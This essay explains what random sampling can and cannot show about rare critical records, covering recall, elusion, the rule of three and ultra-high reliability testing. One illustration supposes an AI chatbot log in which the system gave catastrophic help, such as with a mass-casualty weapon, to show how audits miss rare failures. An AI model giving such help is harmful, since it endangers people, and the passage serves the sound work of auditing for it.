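# Finding rare critical items in vast records: what sampling can and cannot assure

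## How a sample stands in for reading everything

Some collections of records are too large for anyone to read. A company in a lawsuit may hold millions of emails and must hand over the relevant ones. A company that runs an AI chatbot keeps logs of conversations and may want to know whether any of them caused serious harm. Software searches the collection, people read what it selects, and someone must then judge whether the search was good enough. To do this, they usually read a random sample of the records the software didn't select and infer from it what the rest contain.

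Sampling works well for things that are fairly common, and it can support a claim that a review found most of the relevant records. It is much weaker for critical items, the handful of records whose absence from the results would change the outcome, such as the one email in which a manager admits he knew of a defect. A review can pass the customary statistical checks even if nobody opened that email.

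Searchers can't reliably judge how much they have found from their own impressions. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program on just under 40,000 documents from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals ran the searches, usually over several rounds, until the lawyer stated in writing that he was satisfied, meaning he believed he had more than 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved material where they expected to find many relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests scored, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate, because relevant documents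 outside the sampled parts weren't counted.

### From first labels to the discard pile

Keyword searching of that kind is still used, but courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved technology-assisted review, in which software learns from human judgements which documents to show reviewers next or to set aside. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe the version they consider most effective when people will read every document before handing it over. It starts with one or more examples of a responsive document, meaning any document that meets the request, whether important or trivial. A statistical model uses the words and phrases in the examples to score every other document by how likely a reviewer would be to call it responsive. Reviewers read and label some of the top-scoring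 documents. The model then retrains on the new labels and updates the ranking, and reviewers take the next batch from the top.

A second arrangement separates training from review. Reviewers label a limited set, training ends, and the model classifies the rest of the collection in a single pass. In some merger investigations, the parties hand over what the model selected without further review.

A review has to stop somewhere, and finding the last relevant documents takes the most reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that relevant documents tend to lie further apart in the ranking as a review proceeds, so each additional percentage point found takes more reading than the one before. Reviewers commonly stop when very few of the top-scoring documents left are responsive and those few add nothing new. This is sensible, but it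 doesn't measure how much the review has found, because the yield falls both when the responsive documents have run out and when the model cannot recognise the ones that remain. This is why there is demand for what Lewis and colleagues call certification, a formal statistical statement, based on a random sample, about how much the review has found.

The unread remainder is the discard pile, which here means only documents that the software set aside and nobody read. Lawyers usually call it the null set, but their definitions differ. The law firm Sidley, describing a patent case over a neck-worn cooling fan, defines it to include documents that reviewers read and rejected. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a commercial review program, limits it to documents that no reviewer has coded and that the model predicts to be irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack (2013)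 had already complained in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* that the field used the same terms for different things.

Reading every document would settle what a collection contains, but it takes a lot of work. For a 2016 research exercise, six professional reviewers worked for six weeks to produce substantially complete labels for 34 topics in a collection of about 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Litigants with several million documents can rarely read them all.

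### One collection, counted in full

An invented collection can illustrate the measures because we know its true numbers, which we wouldn't in a real case. It has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are responsive. Five of the responsive documents are decisive, and these are the critical items in the lawsuit. The reviewers read 40,000 documents and then stop. They judge every document they read correctly, whereas a real team would make some mistakes.

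| | Responsive | Of these, decisive | Not responsive | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read by reviewers | 8,000 | 2 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Discard pile, unread | 2,000 | 3 | 958,000 | 960,000 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 5 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are of the kind sought. With 10,000 such records out of 1,000,000, it is 1%. Lewis and colleagues call prevalences of 1% and 3% typical or even low for legal work, depending on how the parties gathered the documents.

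Recall is the share of the records sought that the review found. For responsive documents it is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%.

Precision is the share of the selected documents that are of the kind sought, and its value depends on what counts as selected. If selection means that the software put the document in front of a reviewer, precision is 8,000 out of 40,000, or 20%. If it means that the reviewer then marked the document as responsive, precision is 100%, because the example assumes that nobody errs. Neither figure measures what the review missed. In Blair and Maron's test, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, found it too simple to say that the lawyers took this as a sign of completeness, since they had asked for more searching on several requests where precision was already above 75%. Recall can also be high when precision is low. Grossman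 and Cormack report that in an antitrust case about airline fares, one defendant's production had a recall of 97% and a precision of 17%, so the other side received 3.5 million documents to get about 600,000 responsive ones.

Elusion is the share of documents in the discard pile that the search was meant to find. Here it is 2,000 out of 960,000, or about 0.21% (one in 480).

Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, is close to useless as a measure at low prevalence. The software in the example sent 8,000 responsive documents to reviewers and correctly set aside 958,000 others, for an accuracy of 96.6%. If it had set aside the entire collection, it would have found nothing, but its accuracy would have been 99%.

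### What the random sample adds

In a real case, nobody knows the figures in the middle row of the table, the 2,000 and the 3. The reviewers know the size of the pile, how many documents they read (40,000), and how many of those were responsive (8,000).

Suppose they now draw 2,400 documents from the pile, giving each the same chance of selection. The sample is one four-hundredth of the pile, so on average it will contain five of the 2,000 responsive documents. The reviewers work backward from the sample. If they find five responsive documents in 2,400, or 0.21%, they apply that rate to all 960,000 documents and estimate that the pile holds 2,000. This estimate depends on the draw being random and the reader judging the sampled documents correctly, but not on the quality of the software or anyone's understanding of the case. Grossman and Cormack add that the reader should work blind, with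 documents from the pile mixed among those the review selected, because people judge differently when they know which is which.

The count also depends on luck, and another sample from the same pile might easily contain two responsive documents, or nine. Statisticians therefore report a range, or here just its upper bound, which is the highest rate compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level, by convention 95%. For five responsive documents in 2,400, the upper bound is about 0.44%, or some 4,200 documents in the whole pile. If the pile held more than that, a sample of this size would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of containing five or fewer.

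The 95% means that someone who computes bounds this way in many cases will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. Grossman and Cormack warn against the common mistake of reading it as the share of documents found. They also object to the standard request for a sample "with a 2% margin of error", which online calculators translate into about 2,400 documents. The 2% is a percentage of the whole population sampled, so for the entire invented collection it would mean plus or minus 20,000 documents, in a search for 10,000. A useful range can be calculated only after someone has read the sample and counted the relevant documents in it.

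Halving the margin of error requires reading about four times as many documents, and a larger sample does not correct for drawing from the wrong place. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says that reading only the discard pile can lead to an overestimate of recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected.

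### Share found, number left, and whether any critical item is left

People who ask whether a review was complete may want to know any of three things, and the answers can point in different directions.

They may want to know what share of the responsive documents the review found. In the invented collection, it found 80%. Grossman and Cormack consider an estimate of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review if an independent blind reader properly measured it, so this review would have a good chance of passing.

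Or they may want to know how many responsive documents are left. The answer is 2,000, which can't be worked out from the 80% recall alone, because the same recall in a collection with 100 responsive documents would leave 20. Elusion gives the number only when multiplied by the size of the pile. A rate of 0.21% sounds negligible, but whether 2,000 unread responsive documents are negligible depends on what is in them. Litigants do argue about this. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, according to the ruling on FindLaw, a sample of Deal Genius's null set led it to hand over two documents. O2COOL wanted further searches. Deal Genius refused, partly on the ground that the proposed search term would not target anything even remotely connected to those two. They disagreed about the kind of document still to be found, which even an exact elusion rate could not have settled.

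The review found two of the five decisive documents, so three are still in the pile. Its recall for decisive documents is therefore 40%, half its recall for responsive ones. The sample of 2,400 is almost certain not to reveal this. It contains one in 400 of the documents in the pile, so the expected number of decisive documents in it is 0.0075, and more than 99 in 100 such samples would contain none. For an even chance of finding at least one of the three, the reviewers would have to read nearly 200,000 documents, about a fifth of the pile. Grossman and Cormack's 70% to 80% applies only if the check itself turns up no novel or important documents. That condition is a good one, but samples of this size from this collection would almost always meet it despite the three decisive documents the review missed.

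Few studies have measured both kinds of recall on real data. Blair did so with the 1985 data, in which the lawyers had graded each relevant document as vital, satisfactory or marginally relevant. They had said beforehand that they needed 75% of all relevant documents and every vital one. Recall was 48.2% for vital documents, give or take 14.8 points, and 20% for relevant documents as a whole. The gap may be smaller than this, because Blair left out 13 requests for which no vital document turned up in either the results or the samples. If each of those requests had a vital document that everyone missed, recall for vital documents would drop to 32.6%, no longer significantly different from the overall figure. In the invented collection the gap runs the other way, and an overall recall of 80% is compatible with a gap in either direction.

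A second invented collection is a log of one billion conversations between people and an AI system. In 100 of them, the system did something catastrophic, such as giving someone working help with a weapon capable of mass killing. The prevalence of these conversations is one in ten million, so they are 50 times rarer than the decisive documents in the lawsuit. Even someone who read a million conversations drawn at random would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any. The company would more likely run a screen, an automatic classifier that checks every conversation and flags some for closer reading. If the screen flagged 99 of the 100, its recall would be 99%, well above what lawyers expect of a document review, but one catastrophic conversation would remain among the nearly one billion that nobody had read.

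## What it proves when a sample finds nothing

A random sample from a pile with three decisive documents in it will usually contain none of them. How much reviewers learn from finding nothing depends on how surprising that result would be if critical items were there. If the sample would probably have missed them anyway, the reviewers have learned almost nothing.

### The chance of catching at least one

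Call the number of records in the pile N, the number of critical items among them d, and the size of the sample n. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n records out of N, where C stands for the number of combinations, and a random draw makes them all equally likely. Of these, C(N − d, n) avoid every critical item. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. It describes draws in which no record can come up twice.

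The combinations are huge numbers, so it is easier to calculate the chance one critical item at a time. The sample leaves N − n records unread, so the chance that it misses any one critical item is (N − n)/N. If it misses that item, the chance that it also misses the next is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all d items. The chance of missing them all is the product of these d factors. When d is small, the factors are nearly equal and the product is about (1 − n/N)^d.

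Suppose the reviewers in the invented lawsuit read a sample of 1,500 of the 960,000 documents in the discard pile. That is one document in 640, so the sample has a 639/640 chance of missing each of the three decisive documents, and about a 99.5% chance of missing all three.

A more familiar approximation looks at the draws instead. Each draw hits a critical item with a chance of d/N, so n draws catch at least one with a chance of about

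1 − (1 − d/N)^n

This approximation assumes that the reviewers put each document back before drawing the next. With 1,500 draws from 960,000, that makes no practical difference, and the answer is again about 0.5%. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the sample is a large part of the pile. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three, the reviewers need (1 − n/N)^3 to fall to 0.05, which means reading about 606,000 documents, or 63% of the pile. The approximation gives about 959,000 draws, because it includes repeat draws of documents they have already read.

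Even a sample of 606,000 documents would include all three decisive ones only about a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance of catching all three, the reviewers would have to read about 944,000 documents, or 98% of the pile, so a lawyer who needs every decisive document would save little reading by sampling.

A random sample of one million conversations from the log of one billion has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one of the 100 catastrophic ones. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 29.5 million. That is only 3% of the log, compared with 63% of the discard pile, because the sample needs to include only one of the 100. If the log held a single catastrophic conversation, the company would have to read 950 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

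### The rule of three

These calculations start from a known d. Real reviewers have to work back from the empty sample to an upper bound. Write p for the share of critical items in the pile. A sample of n is empty with a chance of about (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

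Doctors know this as the rule of three and usually trace it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the rule for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives a maximum risk of 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. So a surgeon with 30 operations and no deaths may still have a technique that kills one patient in eleven. A BMJ blog post applies the rule to planning drug trials. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

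If the 1,500 documents contain nothing decisive, the upper bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. For the whole pile, that means up to 1,920 decisive documents, when the true number is three. If a sample of a million conversations contains no catastrophic ones, the upper bound is three per million, or about 3,000 in the whole log, when the true number is 100. Both bounds are correct but far too high to be very reassuring.

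*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. Suppose the discard pile consists of the mail of ten employees, 96,000 documents each, and the reviewers read 150 from each and find nothing decisive. The rule gives a bound of 2%, or 1,920 documents, for each employee, and the ten bounds add up to 19,200. But if the pile held that many decisive documents, all ten samples would be very unlikely to find none. Treating the samples as a single one of 1,500 gives a bound of 1,920 for the whole pile.

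### Rates, counts and absence

The rule of three doesn't include the number of records in the pile. As long as the sample is a small part of the pile, a bigger pile hardly needs a bigger sample to put a limit on the rate of critical items, which tends to surprise people. Keeping the same limit on the number of critical items does take a bigger sample as the pile grows, as a sample of 1,500 shows when it comes from piles of different sizes.

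| Documents in the pile | Upper bound on the rate after an empty sample of 1,500 | Documents this rate allows | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 | 0.2% | 192 | 60,600 |
| 960,000 | 0.2% | 1,920 | 606,000 |
| 96,000,000 | 0.2% | 192,000 | 60.6 million |

A sample of 1,500 documents from any of the three piles is enough to check whether the search left behind less than 0.2% of some common kind of document, but someone worried about three particular documents has to read 63% of the pile, whichever pile it is.

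The bound 3/n stays above zero for any sample short of the whole pile. An empty sample counts strongly only against rates that would have made it surprising, which very low rates never do. If the discard pile held 2,000 decisive documents, a sample of 1,500 would be empty only about 4% of the time, so an empty sample is good evidence against a number that large. But if the pile held three, the sample would be empty 99.5% of the time, and if it held none, 100% of the time. The reviewers can't use an empty sample to distinguish those two cases, so finding nothing decisive in 1,500 documents doesn't show that the pile contains nothing decisive.

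### Starting from a prior belief

The upper bound doesn't account for what the reviewers believed before they drew the sample. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst expresses those beliefs by giving each possibility a prior probability, multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed result if that possibility were true, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The results are called posterior probabilities.

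Suppose a lawyer thinks it equally likely that the discard pile holds no decisive documents and that it holds three. A sample of 1,500 is certain to find nothing in the first case and 99.5% likely to find nothing in the second, so an empty sample raises her probability that the pile holds none from 50% to 50.1%. An empty sample of 606,000 would raise it to about 95%.

In a more detailed example, before anyone reads any conversations, the company estimates a 50% chance that the log contains no catastrophic ones, a 25% chance that it contains 100, and a 25% chance that it contains 10,000. The company then reads a million conversations at random and finds no catastrophic ones.

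| Catastrophic conversations in the log | Prior | Chance that a million conversations include none | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 69% |
| 100 | 25% | 90.5% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.005% | under 0.01% |

The reading was worth doing because it all but eliminated the worst possibility, 10,000 catastrophic items, and reduced the total probability that the log contains any from 50% to 31%. But the probability of exactly 100 rose from 25% to 31%. An empty sample is nearly as likely with 100 as with none, so both possibilities gained probability when 10,000 became less likely.

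Analysts who don't want to defend a prior sometimes choose one meant to express ignorance, such as one that treats every number of decisive documents from 0 to 960,000 as equally likely. The resulting upper bound is almost identical to the one from the rule of three. However, the same prior gives the pile only a 0.16% chance of being clean after an empty sample of 1,500 (1,501 divided by 960,001). That figure is absurdly low because the prior gave a clean pile less than one chance in 960,000 to begin with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against such priors for samples with no finds, because different versions of "ignorance" can lead to conflicting advice and a figure chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and choosing a prior that reflects what one actually knows.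 That is sensible, although with samples this uninformative the answer will depend mostly on the prior.

### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced the same statistical problem when computers began controlling aircraft and reactors. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A test run without failures is a sample of the program's possible behaviour that finds nothing, and two papers in 1993 examined how long such a run would have to be to demonstrate such reliability.

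*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the formula above, in which a program that fails on each input with probability p fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

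Finding and fixing bugs along the way didn't make the method practical. They extended the trend in failure rates from six experimental programs and estimated that testers would need 45,000 to 680,000 years just to encounter the last bug that had to be removed. They allowed an exception for a system that receives one input a month in real use but can be tested at ten inputs a second, which would need only about 16 days. The exception doesn't help with flight control software, which takes in ten or more inputs every second of the flight.

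Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the Bayesian side. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, they showed that after t0 hours without failure the chance of getting through a further t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds that the next thousand will also be clean, and even odds for a billion hours would require a billion clean hours first.

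They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to accept a shorter test. In one of their examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it passes a test of a thousand hours. To be satisfied, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so the final confidence depends almost entirely on the observer's reasons for the earlier belief.

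Littlewood and Strigini examined the other reasons engineers have for trusting a system such as a reactor's shutdown system, and found them too weak for requirements this strict. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A good record for the development method helps, but if all n past projects succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far short of a billion to one.

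Later work from the same research group calculated how much prior evidence can reduce the testing required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about one fatality per 92 million miles, so by the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. If the developers have good grounds, before any road testing, for being 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the required distance falls to 69 million miles. This figure assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%, which is that the car is just barely worse than a human driver and therefore hardest to expose by driving.

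Developers who start with 90% confidence need less driving because their odds are already 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by only about 2.1. Developers who start with 10% confidence have odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

So the reply is right that prior evidence can help, but in this example a strong belief cut the testing only by a factor of four, and the 1993 problems needed cuts by factors of thousands or more. The belief also needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying the simple backup systems that bring the car to a stop, and looking at what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. No amount of driving could support a claim that the car is safer than the hundredfold figure, because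 the prior contains nothing about rates below it.

The number of failure-free tests needed also depends on how precisely the assessor specifies a prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a program that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. If the assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad then divided the failure rates into three broad ranges, kept only the total probability that the prior gave each range, and assumed the worst case within it. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges began and ended. Most of the apparent assurance had come from the exact shape of the prior, for which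 an assessor will seldom have evidence. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating extremely low failure rates often remains infeasible.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument after twenty years. They added that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program judging the results was correct.

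The useful prior evidence for a discard pile would be earlier reviews, run in the same way, whose discard piles somebody later read in full. If none of ten such piles contained a decisive document, the formula for successful projects would give the next pile about a 92% chance of being clean. Finding nothing in a sample of 1,500 from that next pile would hardly raise the chance further.

### What a random draw does secure

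Random sampling is weak at finding a handful of items, but it has an advantage that no search has. The chance of catching a critical item depends only on N, d and n, so reviewers don't have to predict what the items look like, who wrote them or where in the collection they are. A keyword search requires someone to guess which words the items contain, and a trained model needs examples that resemble the items still missing.

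For the same reason, nobody can hide a record from a draw that is unpredictable and covers the complete collection. An email about the defect written in private code words may escape both the keywords and the model, but it is as likely to enter the sample as any newsletter. The reader must then recognise it for what it is. Someone who learns beforehand which records will be drawn can remove the damaging ones, and an email deleted before the collection was made cannot be drawn at all. A company can also halve the chance that a sample of 1,500 includes one of the three decisive documents by adding 960,000 newsletters to the discard pile.

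It also does not matter that critical items often come in clusters, such as several emails in one exchange, as long as the reviewers draw single documents and not whole exchanges. With a fixed set of documents, the random draw makes the formula valid without assuming that the documents are independent of each other. In safety testing, the formula does assume that each trial fails or succeeds independently, and Salako and Muhammad point to work showing that small departures from this assumption can change the result considerably. The formula given here requires every record to have the same chance of selection; a later section covers samples that deliberately favour some records.

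But a random sample covers only the records that were in the collection when it was drawn. A sample of September's conversations supports a bound for September, and applying that bound to October requires assuming that October is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more evidence can be needed when such an assumption is in doubt. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, which is enough to support the claim there. If the developers are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the claim carries over without further driving. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million fatality-free miles in the second city, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a car that stays on the same roads from autumn and winter into spring and summer, because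 the mix of dangerous situations changes with the season. The company with the conversation log is in a similar position whenever it updates its model or its users start asking for different things. Estimating how often a rare failure will happen in future conversations is forecasting, and it needs assumptions that a random sample of past conversations does not provide.

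## Elusion tests and recall estimates

Most samples from a discard pile contain a few responsive documents. Lawyers use that number to estimate how many the review missed and what share it found, a check they call an elusion test.

### From three finds to a recall figure

The reviewers in the invented lawsuit have read 40,000 documents, marked 8,000 of them as responsive and left 960,000 in the discard pile. For the elusion test, they draw 1,500 documents at random from the pile and read them all. Three are responsive, so elusion in the sample is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If the whole pile has the same rate, it holds 0.002 × 960,000 = 1,920 responsive documents. Recall is the number found divided by the number found plus the number missed:

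8,000 / (8,000 + 1,920) = 80.6%

The true recall is 80%, so the estimate is very close, but the reviewers were lucky. A sample of 1,500 from this pile contains 3.1 responsive documents on average. Nearly one sample in five contains one or none, which gives a recall estimate of 93% or 100%. About one in ten contains six or more, which gives an estimate of 68% or less.

The reviewers should therefore calculate recall from a range of elusion rates as well as from the single estimate. For three responsive documents in a sample of 1,500, the exact 95% interval for elusion runs from 0.041% to 0.58%, or from about 400 to 5,600 documents in the pile. At the lower rate, a sample of that size would contain three or more responsive documents only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the 8,000 responsive documents found by totals of 8,400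 and 13,600 gives a recall between 59% and 95%. Someone who needs only a lower bound on recall can assign the whole 5% risk of error to that bound, which raises it to about 62%. By either calculation, a review with an estimated recall of 81% may have missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

The calculation treats the 8,000 as exact. Relativity's review software does the same, treating all earlier coding decisions as correct. Its method for handling gaps in the sample is more cautious. It counts any sampled document the reader skips as responsive, which raises the elusion estimate and lowers the recall estimate.

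The same sample result can imply very different recall in different reviews, depending on how many responsive documents each review has already found. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, Lilith Bat-Leah describes two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five responsive ones, which puts the number missed between 400 and 3,000. One review had already found 30,000 responsive documents, so its recall is between 91% and 99%. The other had found 4,000, so its recall is between 57% and 91%.

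She recommends working backward from the required recall to choose the sample size. If the second review found 4,000 responsive documents and must show at least 75% recall, there can be no more than 5,333 in total. It can therefore have missed at most 1,333, an elusion of 1.33%. If the reviewers expect the true rate to be about 0.65%, they need a sample of 1,078 with no more than seven responsive documents. In her example they find three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the required 75%.

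### Low elusion in a failed review

Parties sometimes quote the elusion rate alone, which nearly always sounds reassuring. Suppose the software in the invented lawsuit is broken and sets documents aside at random. Responsive documents make up 1% of the collection, so they also make up about 1% of the discard pile. Reviewers receive 40,000 documents, of which about 400 are responsive, so recall is 4%. If the reviewers received no documents at all, the entire collection would be in the discard pile, elusion would be exactly 1%, and recall would be zero. If the parties had agreed to accept an elusion of up to 1%, even this review would pass a test on a sample of 1,500 documents more often than not.

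An elusion rate can only be interpreted alongside the number of responsive documents in the collection:

recall = 1 − (elusion × documents in the pile) / (all responsive documents)

The table keeps the pile at 960,000 and the elusion at 0.2%, and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence in the collection of 1,000,000 | All responsive documents | Missed at 0.2% elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
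| 3% | 30,000 | 1,920 | 94% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,920 | 81% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1,920 | 62% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,920 | 4% |

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a similar warning about measuring missed relevant documents as a share of the whole collection. If 1% of the collection is relevant, an audit that proves this share is at most 0.5% proves only that recall is at least 50%.

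Adding 960,000 newsletters to the discard pile would also halve the elusion rate, but it would leave recall unchanged.

### Sampling for recall directly

Reviewers can also estimate recall without measuring elusion. They draw a random sample from the whole collection, including documents they have already read, and identify the responsive ones. They estimate recall as the share of these that the review had found. Practitioners call this sample a control set when they draw it at the start and keep it separate from the documents that train the software.

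Only the responsive documents in the sample count towards this estimate. If there are r of them and the true recall is p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/r)

The margin is widest when p is one half, and narrowing it to five percentage points then takes 385 responsive documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that at a prevalence of 1%, reviewers must read an average of 38,500 sampled documents to find that many. The entire review in the invented lawsuit required reading 40,000 documents. If the reviewers already know that recall is near 80%, 246 responsive documents are enough, but finding them still means reading an average of 24,600.

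An elusion test needs fewer documents than a control set because the reviewers already know how many responsive documents they found, and the sample only has to estimate how many they missed. In the ACEDS example, a control set would have needed around 5,000 documents for a margin of five points, while the elusion test needed 1,078. The difference is partly because the elusion test had a less demanding goal, which was only to show that recall was above 75%.

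Direct sampling doesn't work for the five decisive documents in the invented lawsuit, because no sample can contain 385 of them. A sample of 38,500 documents has an 82% chance of containing none of the five, and then it gives no estimate of their recall. If it contains one, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the review had found that document. Reading the whole collection would show that the review found two of the five, but that would be a full count, not an estimate.

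Practitioners also disagree about which documents a review has "found". Relativity's software counts the documents that reviewers marked as responsive. If the user sets a cutoff score, it also counts unread documents above the cutoff, because the user presumably means to hand them over. *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and colleagues, 2023) traces the many competing recall formulas, some of which give logically impossible results, to conflicting assumptions about what counts as a prediction by the software. A recall figure therefore needs a description of which documents count as found.

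### How wide an honest interval is

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied recall estimates based on two random samples, one from the documents a search retrieved and one from the rest. In one example, the search had retrieved 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000, so its true recall was 25%. With 100 documents sampled from each part, the estimates averaged 31%.

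The recall estimates were too high on average because errors in the two directions don't cancel out. The sample from the missed part contains about three relevant documents on average. If it contains none, which happens almost 5% of the time, the estimated recall jumps to 100%. No equally likely error in the other direction lowers the estimate by as much. In the invented lawsuit, where the sample is larger and recall is higher, the same effect adds only about one percentage point. Webber also noticed that people who evaluate their own search and report only a point estimate have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a document they missed.

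The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for recall was to assume that the estimates follow a symmetrical bell curve. Webber tested this on simulated legal collections of 500,000 to 50 million documents, with prevalence and recall modelled on results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search systems on shared collections. Intervals meant to contain the true recall 95% of the time did so 86% of the time. When the sample from the unretrieved part contained no relevant documents, the method gave a recall of 100% with no uncertainty.

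The bell-curve method was about right for many collections but badly wrong for some, and an evaluator can't tell from the sample which kind of collection it came from. One team in the 2009 TREC legal exercise had an estimated recall of 77.8% on one topic. The method gave an interval of 48.5% to 107%, although the team was known to have missed some relevant documents. On another topic, where the same team's estimated recall was 86.5%, the method gave 83% to 90%, while Webber's preferred method gave 62% to 88%.

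Webber's method starts from a weak prior belief about the number of relevant documents in the retrieved part of the collection and in the rest, then updates it with the sample results. A computer draws 40,000 pairs of plausible values for these two numbers and calculates recall for each pair. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In the simulated legal collections, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, but they were 28 percentage points wide on average, even though the samples averaged about 820 retrieved documents and 3,170 others. This suggests that the range of 59% to 95% from the elusion test of 1,500 isn't unusually wide.

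Webber recommends drawing most of the sample from the unretrieved documents. For the searches he examined, taking 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the unretrieved ones gave intervals close to the narrowest possible. Halving the width of a wide interval can take more than four times as many documents, because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size only once the interval is well under 50 percentage points wide. His intervals contain the true recall 95% of the time only on average across many collections, and they assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

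### Stopping when the estimate looks good enough

All of this assumes that reviewers finish before they test. But many teams use a control set during the review. After each batch, they calculate what share of the responsive documents in the control set they have found so far, and they stop the first time it reaches their goal. Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the result.

Their example is a large collection in which every document is responsive. The goal is a recall of 50%, and the control set contains ten documents. The team stops on reaching the fifth of them. Ten randomly placed documents divide the order of review into eleven stretches of equal average length, and the fifth document comes at the end of the fifth stretch. On average, the team therefore stops 5/11 of the way through, at a recall of about 45%. For a control set of n documents (an even number) and a collection of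 N, the expected recall is

1/2 × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

With 100 documents in the control set it would be 49.5%, so the average shortfall soon becomes small, but the chance of falling short remains large. A team with ten control documents misses the goal whenever at least five of them come in the first half of the review, which happens 62% of the time. With 100 control documents, the team still misses it 54% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that a team that stops as soon as even an unbiased estimate equals the goal can expect to miss the goal about half the time.

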